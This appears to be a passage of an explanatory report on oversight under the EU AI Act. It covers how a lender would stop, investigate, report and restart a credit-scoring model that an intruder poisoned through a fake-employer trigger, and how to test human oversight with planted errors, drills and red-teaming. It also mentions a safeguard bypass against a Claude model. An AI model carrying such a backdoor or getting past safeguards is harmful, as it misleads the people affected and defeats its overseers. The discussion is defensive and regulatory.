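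The lender could limit the system instead of stopping it, for example by blocking applications that name the employer. That would prevent 30 wrong approvals a day but not the 30 wrong refusals, which nobody has noticed yet. When the model itself may be poisoned, it is safer to stop using that version. If the lender also delays every decision by two days, it can withdraw the most recent 4,000, including about 120 altered ones, before they take effect.

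Deciding 2,000 applications a day by hand, at 12 minutes each, would take 400 hours of work a day, or nearly 60 officers. The more realistic fallback is the previous version of the model, with officers deciding the largest loans. The lender first has to check that this version predates the intrusion. It should also tell the vendor and the authority that the old version is in use, because Article 26(5) requires suspending the "system", and an authority might consider the old version part of the same system.

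### Keeping the evidence

If it is safe, the security team should disconnect the affected server rather than switch it off, because switching it off erases the contents of its memory, including traces of the intruder's tools. The team should then copy the model, the update file, the logs, the applicant data and the records of who logged in, and note who made each copy and when. But if a pipe is about to burst, the overseer should stop the system at once, even if that destroys evidence.

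None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies what an organisation must preserve after a stop. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives some indirect help by listing changes that can impair an investigation, such as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Software that automatically deletes old log entries can easily cause such a change by accident, so the team should turn off automatic deletion on the first day.

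### Finding the affected decisions

At ten minutes each, reviewing all 24,000 decisions would take 4,000 hours. Ten officers working seven hours a day would need 57 working days. The following log fields can narrow the search:

| Log field | What the lender can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time and application number | List every decision from the 12 days |
| Fingerprint of the model file | Confirm which decisions the poisoned version made (24,000) |
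| The exact data the system used | Run the same applications through the previous version |
| Score, cut-off and outcome | Find the decisions on which the two versions differ (2,400) |
| The officer's action | Identify outputs that an officer has already overridden |
| Recipients of the score | Send each of them the correction |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. A version number is not enough, because an intruder can replace the model and leave the number unchanged.

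The two versions disagree on 2,400 applications. The attack caused 720 of these disagreements, and legitimate improvements in the same update caused the other 1,680. Officers can review all 2,400 applications in 400 hours, or about six working days for ten officers. Searching the files for the fictitious employer would be faster, but it would find only the 360 wrong approvals, not the wrong refusals.

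Without the exact input data, the lender would have to make the comparison using current data, and some applicants' incomes or debts will have changed since they applied.

The comparison misses any decision on which both versions are wrong, for instance because the intruder also changed the applicant's data. The lender should therefore check a random sample of the 21,600 decisions it excluded. If officers review 300 of them and find none altered, the lender can be about 95% confident that the attack altered fewer than 1% of the excluded decisions, which could still affect up to 216 people. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews, or 500 hours, which is more than the main review.

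### What the law requires of logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a vendor of credit-scoring software has to decide for itself which fields are useful to record.

The table of contents of the May 2026 draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, includes clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, storing and retaining logs, and protecting them. It also lists clauses on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system, and events that help the deployer to monitor it. No heading refers to finding the people affected by a faulty version. A provider should test whether its logs make this possible, perhaps by choosing an old version and trying to list every decision made with it.

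Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months is ample for an attack that lasts 12 days, but if an attack goes unnoticed for eight months, a deployer that keeps only the minimum will have lost the first two months of logs. Keeping everything for longer reduces privacy, because the logs contain people's incomes and debts. A reasonable compromise is to keep the application numbers and model fingerprints for longer than the full data. After the full data is deleted, the lender could still identify the people at risk but could not rerun their applications.

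### Correcting many decisions at once

The lender could save 400 hours of work by automatically restoring the previous version's result in all 2,400 cases. This would correct the 720 altered decisions but also undo 1,680 legitimate ones. If the update's improvements were sound, seven in ten of the reversals would be mistakes.

It is better to take only reversible steps in bulk and make final decisions individually. On the first day, the lender could hold every loan among the 2,400 that it has not yet paid out and ask everyone who received one of these scores not to rely on it. Meanwhile, the fraud team could try to recover the money already paid to the accomplices.

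Officers should then review the refusals before the remaining approvals, because a wrongly refused applicant may be about to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender should offer these applicants the terms available on the day they applied, so that they don't pay for any rise in interest rates since the attack.

### Whom to tell, and by when

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The lender should call the vendor on a phone number it had before the attack, because the intruder may be reading the vendor's email.

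The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the provider's own reporting deadlines. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

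It is unclear whether the attack on the lender is a "serious incident". The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft would limit this last category to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. The attack would fit that example closely if the poisoned update had caused refusals by postcode, but it is less clear that 360 refusals scattered across the country qualify. Filing an early, incomplete report would be safer.

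The vendor may also have less time than the lender expects. If lenders in several countries installed the update, the attack could count as a widespread infringement, which has the two-day deadline. According to the draft, that deadline applies only if the event is also a serious incident.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed Articles 12, 14, 20 and 26, but not Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists as applying from 2 August 2026. Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

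Under the Omnibus, a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and certain systems that financial institutions provide. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after sale.

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but it had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026.

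### Overlapping reports

The same attack may require reports under other laws, some of them with much shorter deadlines:

| Law | Who reports | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of the high-risk system | 15, ten or two days |
| NIS2, on the security of important services | Operators such as water companies | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
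| Cyber Resilience Act, on products with digital elements | Manufacturer | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026, cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They might apply if the vendor sells software that lenders install on their own computers. A bank must also report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which generally applies to financial firms in place of NIS2.

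Article 73(9) reduces some of this duplication. If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, then under the AI Act it has to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The European Commission's draft applies this to systems in sectors such as water and electricity because of NIS2, and to financial entities because of DORA. But Article 73(9)'s exemption depends on whether the provider is subject to such rules. A water company that bought its AI from a software vendor may have to report under NIS2, while the vendor may not be subject to NIS2. The Commission has promised to clarify the overlap later.

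A poisoned scoring system may keep running, so a team that looks only for outages would miss the incident. The lender should keep one dated record of the facts and base every report on it. Otherwise, three teams might give three authorities different start dates for the attack.

### Repairing the system without destroying the evidence

Article 20(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, requires a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules to "immediately take the necessary corrective actions", which may mean correcting, withdrawing, disabling or recalling the system. The provider must also inform deployers where applicable, so the vendor has to warn the other lenders that installed the update. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it.

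However, under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Overwriting the poisoned model may destroy the best evidence of how the attack worked, but if the vendor waits too long, its customers may keep using that model.

The conflict is less serious than it appears. The vendor has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission, and a short message should be enough. As worded, the prohibition covers investigations, not stopping or repairing the system. It binds the vendor as provider, so it affects the lender only if the lender could not reach the vendor and has taken over its duties.

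In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets the prohibition more broadly, to cover any change that could negatively affect the authorities' assessment, including software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved. Blocking the intruder's account is a configuration change, so on a literal reading the vendor might have to write to the authority before doing it. The Commission cannot have intended this, and the final guidance should explicitly exempt emergency containment.

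In most cases, the vendor can comply with both articles if it works in this order:

1. Disconnect the poisoned version and block the intruder's access.
2. Make a complete copy of the poisoned version and check that it matches the original.
3. Tell the authority what it intends to change.
4. Install a clean version on separate servers.
5. Investigate on the copy.

The vendor should use a copy even for its first enquiries. Article 73(6) describes an investigation that follows the report, but the vendor may have to investigate before it knows whether there is anything to report.

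Physical products are harder to preserve as evidence. Copying a surgical robot's software does not record a worn joint or a loose cable, so the hospital may have to set the whole robot aside and use another. If the hospital has only one, it would have to postpone operations to preserve the evidence.

### Who may authorise a restart

The AI Act does not say who may restart a system, so the lender should decide this in advance. It could require two signatures, with the head of security confirming that the attack is over and the head of lending confirming that the scores are right. The vendor should supply evidence but not make the decision, because it has an interest in declaring its product repaired. The lender should also ask the authority whether it plans to intervene. Under Article 73(8), the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, so a lender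 that restarts before then may have to stop again.

Before signing, the two managers should see evidence that:

- the security teams know how the intruder got in and have closed that route;
- someone has replaced every password the intruder could have read;
- the vendor built the new version from data and software it has checked;
- the new version gives the right results for the 720 altered applications and for a sample of ordinary ones;
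- the alarm, the logs and the stop still work after the repair.

If nobody can establish how the intruder got in, the lender might restart with an older version of the system on new servers, limit the size of the loans the system can approve, and review more of its decisions.

The return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed on 1 July 2026, shows how evidence can guide a restart. The US government had justified its restrictions by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing the model's safeguards, so there was a clear test for the repair. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method, and access returned in stages. But the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the bypass justified the stop. Whoever orders a stop should record the reason and what evidence would justify lifting it,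 because otherwise the company cannot easily prove that it has fixed the problem.

### Restarting in stages

The lender could first let the repaired system score applications without deciding them. It could then let the system decide 200 applications a day, with officers reviewing each one, before returning to the full 2,000. The reviews would take five officers about seven hours a day.

If the new version still altered 3% of decisions, a random 100 decisions, or about half a day of the second stage, would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered one. But if officers recognise only 15% of altered decisions, they would need to review about 660 decisions, which takes more than three days, for the same chance of noticing one. Even then, they would miss an attack that begins on a later date or needs an input that nobody has submitted yet. A trial period therefore cannot replace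 the evidence that the vendor has removed the cause.

A staged restart suits systems that a deployer can divide by customer, region or size of decision. A water company, for example, can return valves to the AI's control one district at a time. A hospital cannot divide a surgical robot this way, but it can test the robot without a patient and then begin with simple operations. When going without a system causes harm, as with a triage tool in an overcrowded emergency department, the deployer may have to restart it earlier and supervise it more closely.

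### When an attacker wants the system to stop

An attacker who cannot control a system may still benefit from making the lender stop it needlessly. The attacker might want to extort the lender or force it onto a weaker fallback, such as tired officers or an old model with a known flaw. False evidence is easy to produce. A few applications naming a fictitious employer, followed by an anonymous tip, would look much like the real attack. Since Article 26(5) requires suspension on reasonable suspicion, convincing false evidence could even create a legal duty to stop.

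The lender can respond by keeping the first stop short, so that it delays fewer applications. If 250 applications arrive each hour, a two-hour pause delays about 500 of them, compared with 6,000 for a three-day stop. The lender should not demand proof before every stop, since that would also delay its response to real attacks.

In those two hours, the lender can run recent applications through the previous version and have an officer review 12 on which the two versions disagree. In the invented attack, 30% of those disagreements were altered decisions, so a sample of 12 would include at least one altered decision about 99% of the time. If the officer finds nothing wrong and the other evidence is consistent with that, the lender can resume. A person should make that decision, because an attacker could wait for an automatic restart.

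Repeated false alarms also teach staff to ignore the next one. An attacker might provoke several needless stops before launching the main attack. The security team should therefore investigate a provoked stop as an attack, even if the model turns out to be uncompromised.

An attacker could also exploit the repair, for example by phoning the lender, posing as the vendor and offering an emergency update. The lender should call back on a number it already has and check the update's digital signature. But the update that caused the original damage also came from the vendor, possibly with a valid signature, so the lender should also test the new update on past applications before using it on new ones.

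## Testing whether oversight works

Every step in a recovery plan depends on people and equipment that may never have been through a real emergency. A deployer can test them beforehand by deliberately causing a fault in safe conditions and measuring what happens. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts such tests with checklists, which might cover only whether a stop button exists. Tests with people cost more than checklists and require expertise in psychology or user research, but a system can pass a checklist and still have ineffective oversight.

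Checklists for Article 14 already exist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question about whether overseers are "adequately trained" to recognise the system's risks, which can't be answered without first deciding what counts as adequate. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes an item that is easier to test, confirming that a human operator can take control at any time. An auditor could pick a random moment, ask the overseer to take control, and time how long that takes.

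### Five measurements

| Measurement | Test | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Mix cases with known errors into the overseers' normal work | Loan officers let 24 of 60 errors through |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed | Have a panel establish the right answers for a sample of outputs, then see which correct ones the overseers change | Officers change 10 of 100 correct decisions |
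| Time from fault to halt | Simulate a fault and time every step until the system reaches a safe state | The overseer presses the button in time, but the valves respond too late |
| Time to a working fallback | Stop the system and wait until staff are handling the planned minimum workload | Staff start within ten minutes but can decide only 105 of 600 applications a day |
| Share of affected decisions recovered | Run a faulty version on copies of old cases, then ask staff to find and correct its decisions | Staff find the wrong approvals but none of the wrong refusals |

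The first two should be assessed together, because an officer who objected to everything would catch every planted error. The deployer should also set the pass marks before the test. Otherwise, as *How to Test for Compliance* warns, it can afterwards defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

The pass mark for an oversight test can be based on the harm at stake. The loan officer in the earlier example caught 30 of the 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. If changing a correct decision is as harmful as missing an error, the officer does more good than harm only by changing fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2%.

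### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted errors to test baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a prohibited item to the X-ray image of a real bag. A message on the screen appears when the screener reports the item, or reveals the miss if they don't report it within a set time. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see.

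At many airports, a screener who catches too few planted threat images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough results for statistical analysis and using a large, representative library of threats. Data from 728 screeners at one European airport suggest that a reasonably reliable individual score takes about 100 images, if they are not too easy. The scores also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, which is good evidence that planted cases can measure a real ability.

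A bank could copy the method by taking an old loan application, changing the name, dividing the income by ten and putting the file in an officer's queue. Its software would have to detect the file and stop any letter or score from leaving the bank. Planted files also make errors more common, which may make officers more alert than usual. If the bank plants files all year round, the test will at least match the officers' normal conditions.

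### How many cases a test needs

If an overseer's true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all of 59 planted errors would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. An overseer who catches all 59 therefore gives the bank 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To support a miss rate below 1%, the overseer must catch all of 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%. A test that allows misses needs more cases:

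| Misses allowed | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The bank has to choose a row in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the confidence level no longer holds.

Good overseers often fail the shortest test, which requires catching all 59 errors. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of passing. That chance rises to 44% with 93 errors and one permitted miss, and to 55% with 124 errors and two permitted misses.

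The same arithmetic works for correct outputs. If officers leave all 99 correct outputs in a test unchanged, the bank can be 95% confident that they wrongly change fewer than 3% of correct outputs, just under the break-even point of 3.2%.

In many experiments on automation bias, people missed far more than 5% of errors, so a bank may first need to estimate its officers' miss rate rather than run a pass-or-fail test. If the officers miss 40 of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably between 30% and 50%. With 400 planted errors and the same share missed, the range would narrow to about 35% to 45%.

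The main drawback is how long the test takes to complete. At six minutes each, officers need about six hours to review 59 files and about 30 hours to review 299. But if the bank plants only two a day among the 210 files its officers review, the test takes six weeks with 59 files and about seven months with 299. The vendor may well update the system before the test ends, and the results might not apply to the new version.

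A pooled result also says little about individuals. If three officers share the 59 cases, one weak officer might see only 20 of them.

### Why planted cases may not resemble attacks

These calculations assume that the planted cases are a random sample of the errors the overseer will face. For typing errors, the bank can approximate such a sample by copying mistakes from its own records. But an attacker looks for the kind of case that officers miss. Officers who catch 299 typing errors may still approve an application from a fake employer for which the attacker has set up a website and a working phone number.

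Officers may also learn the tester's habits. If every planted file has an income with a missing zero, they will soon look for missing zeros.

Red-teaming is more realistic, particularly if the testers see earlier results and can target the officers' weaknesses. If they get 18 of 20 crafted applications past the officers, the bank knows its oversight fails against such attacks, but if the officers catch all 20, the bank knows only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. The bank should therefore report the miss rate for crafted errors separately from the rate for ordinary ones.

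### Unannounced stop drills

In a drill at the water company, an exercise leader could feed the AI a false sensor reading while a technician stood at the valve, ready to take over. The overseer would not know about the drill in advance. The response should be timed from the fault, not the alarm, until the pressure would be safe. Timing each step separately also shows the company what to improve.

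*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that operators typically need two to ten minutes to handle an unexpected situation. The lower figure comes from US Airways Flight 1549, which lost all engine power after hitting birds in 2009. Its very experienced pilots, in a well-designed cockpit, took about two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park consider an exceptional minimum. The 70 seconds allowed for the water overseer's part in the earlier example therefore looks optimistic, although simple and familiar tasks can take less time.

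Johnsen and Park also point out that the Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal disasters all happened between midnight and five in the morning. A company that drills only the day shift could miss the hours when its overseers perform worst.

Complete drills are too disruptive to run in large numbers. Ten successes in ten drills are only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years. The company can get more evidence by testing the parts separately. Engineers can send the stop command hundreds of times on a test rig, including with the AI's server switched off, and overseers can practise their part in a simulator several times a day. A few complete drills are still necessary to reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a locked door between the control room and the manual switch.

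The drill should continue until the fallback works, because opening the emergency plan is not enough. A bank could have its officers decide applications by hand for half a day to check whether their passwords still work and how many applications they can complete. A hospital should test its triage fallback in a simulation or with extra nurses on duty, so that no patient waits longer because of the exercise.

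### Scenario exercises and false displays

A meeting can reveal some weaknesses in oversight. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking whether a control centre can handle everything from normal operation to a crisis. The first version, published in 1990, was for offshore oil and gas production. The latest version covers AI, and users have applied it to a remotely operated platform and an autonomous ferry in Stockholm.

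CRIOP combines checklists, which examine the design and "work as imagined", with scenarios that explore "work as done", meaning what people actually do. Experienced operators, designers and managers take part. At the water company, they could follow the failed sensor step by step, asking who would know what, from which instrument, and what they would do next. They might discover that the alarm sounds in a room that is empty at night. The exercise can help the company choose which drills to run, but it does not produce a reaction time or a miss rate, because the participants only describe what they would do.

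At least one exercise should assume that the overseer's display is wrong, as it might be after an attack. The exercise leader could make a training screen show normal pressure while a separate gauge shows it climbing. In a second round, the screen could show "stopped" while the valves keep moving. The exercise measures how long the overseer takes to act on the independent evidence. It would be a bad result if the overseer restarted the screen, phoned the vendor and waited. In some rounds the gauge should be wrong instead, or overseers will simply learn to distrust the screen.

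### Testing recovery

To test recovery, the lender from the earlier example could run a deliberately faulty version of its scoring system on copies of 24,000 old applications, altering 720 decisions. The recovery team would get the logs but not the list of altered decisions.

If the team searched only for the fictitious employer, it would miss the wrong refusals and recover at most 50%. If it compared two versions of the system, all 720 might appear among the 2,400 differences, but officers who recognised only 60% of the 720 would recover 432. The lender should also count how many legitimate decisions the team reversed.

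Recovery requires more than finding a decision, because old scores may remain in other departments. The lender could correct 59 test records, then check them in every system that received a copy. If all the copies are right, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such corrections fail.

### What official instruments ask for

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) comes closest to a list of measurements. The EDPS designed it as a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, not as a formal compliance test. Its items include tracking the error detection rate, measuring operators' average reaction time, injecting anomalies to record how accurately and quickly operators respond, and periodically testing operators without the system. It has no pass marks, and no item measures the time to a working fallback or the share of affected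 decisions recovered.

Two of the checklist's suggestions need care. It suggests measuring average reaction time, which can hide a failure. If an overseer takes 50 seconds in nine drills and 200 in the tenth, the average is 65 seconds, within the water company's 70-second limit, but the pipe would have burst in the tenth drill. The checklist also gives 10% as an example of the share of decision logs to audit, but the strength of the statistical evidence depends mostly on the number of decisions audited, not the percentage. At a bank that makes 3,000 decisions a week, 10% is 300, and finding no errors in them would support an error rate below 1%. At an agency that makes 100 decisions a year, 10% is ten, and finding no errors would support only a rate below about 26%.

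The guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong outputs. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it to test and train overseers. In the guide's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem and enter the right dose.

AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real ones. The EDPS permits injected anomalies if they don't harm individuals or impair the operators' performance. The EDPS's rule seems better for loan files, because a bank can block them before they take effect. AESIA's caution is clearly right for insulin pumps and surgical robots.

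The draft European standards may eventually provide common testing methods. The draft on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, and the draft on cybersecurity includes red-teaming. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. A planted-error test would make the clause on automation bias more concrete, because an auditor can count how often overseers accept a wrong output.

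### Who does the checking

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of an Annex III system checks its own compliance in every area except biometrics. The provider reviews its quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system meets the requirements. A biometric system needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. For an Annex I product such as a surgical robot, the outside body that assesses the device also covers the AI Act's requirements.

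Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics set in advance, and to ensure that the systems comply with requirements including Article 14. This is a good argument for testing oversight, but Article 9 does not explicitly say that the tests must involve overseers. The legal scholar Johann Laux, writing about an earlier draft of the Act, thought that reading such a duty into it would go too far.

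In a self-assessment, the provider wants its product to pass, and it cannot test staff whom a future customer has yet to hire. It would be sensible for the provider to run one large trial with people who resemble the intended overseers, and for each deployer to repeat a smaller version with its own staff and workload.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a regulator can verify the ability to override, which Article 14 requires, no better than a client can. That is probably true if the regulator sees only documents. An inspector who arrives unannounced and asks for a stop drill would learn much more, although overseers may be more careful with an inspector in the room.

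### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore promise supervision that does not work, which legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms, creates a false sense of security, and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

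Green therefore proposes to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and present empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. If that evidence did not exist, the agency would have to run experiments with people using the algorithm to produce it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

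In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) criticises American policymakers for assuming that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have also caught automated systems' errors. They warn against rejecting human oversight before anyone has defined when it is effective. They define effectiveness by the four conditions that the EDPS adopted, and these conditions help to diagnose why oversight failed a test. If officers miss planted errors because they cannot see the tax return, they lack information, and telling them to concentrate will not help. However, Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough.

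Laux takes Green's evidence seriously but looks for the solution in institutional design. Since overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, institutions should build in distrust of them. Laux's proposals include written justifications, group decisions, rights of appeal, and rotation of auditors, who would then not depend on repeat business from the companies they check. Laux also supports Green's demand for evidence where workable benchmarks exist. Deaths and injuries are fairly uncontroversial benchmarks, but people disagree about what a fair decision is, so a test of fairness can create an illusion of certainty.

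Green's first claim seems too sweeping, because overseers' performance varies so much between studies, but the proposal does not depend on it. Before a bank buys a scoring system, a test should show whether its officers can supervise it. The best objection is the cost, which could be a heavy burden for a small company. Matching the size of the test to the possible harm would reduce that burden, and deployers could share the results of the provider's larger trial.

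### What tests can settle

Tests are most conclusive about equipment. Engineers can determine whether a stop command reaches every valve, how long the system takes to halt, and whether a correction reaches every copy of a score. They can repeat these tests after each update.

Planted cases can give a reliable miss rate for ordinary errors, but only for similar overseers with a similar workload and the same version of the system. Testing oversight against attacks can prove that it fails, but not that it will work against a method nobody has tried.

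Intentions are harder to test, because people may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, but suggests that work that motivates overseers makes good intentions more likely.

Finally, providers and deployers will be the first to decide what pass mark a test should have, and authorities and courts may later disagree with them. A test may show that officers miss 5% of errors, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the missed errors affect people.

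### Blame without control

When oversight fails, the overseer is often the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* begins with the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car alerted its operator to take control 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to respond. The operator had been looking at a phone, and American investigators criticised both the operator and Uber, which was testing the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

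Sterz and colleagues' definition offers a way to divide responsibility in such cases. They argue that people are morally responsible only for what they have the power, knowledge and self-control to affect, and that several parties can share responsibility. The operator could not have acted usefully on the alert, but could have watched the road before it sounded. Uber could have designed an earlier warning and done more to prevent inattention during long, uneventful drives.

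Johnsen and Park argue that operators should not be blamed, especially if their system or training was poor, or if they had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. They recommend the "just culture" of EU aviation law, which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence. Similarly, the EDPS checklist includes searching for root causes after a failure and giving operators the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

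Test results can protect overseers too. A bank that knows its officers miss 40% of planted errors cannot reasonably treat one missed error as a personal failing. But the bank could also misuse the results by ranking officers on very few cases. An officer who normally catches 60% of errors has about a one-in-six chance of catching four or fewer out of ten. The bank should therefore use individual scores only for training until they cover enough cases. It should also keep its drill results where an investigator can find them, because after an accident they may be the best evidence of whether the overseer had a realistic chance to prevent it.
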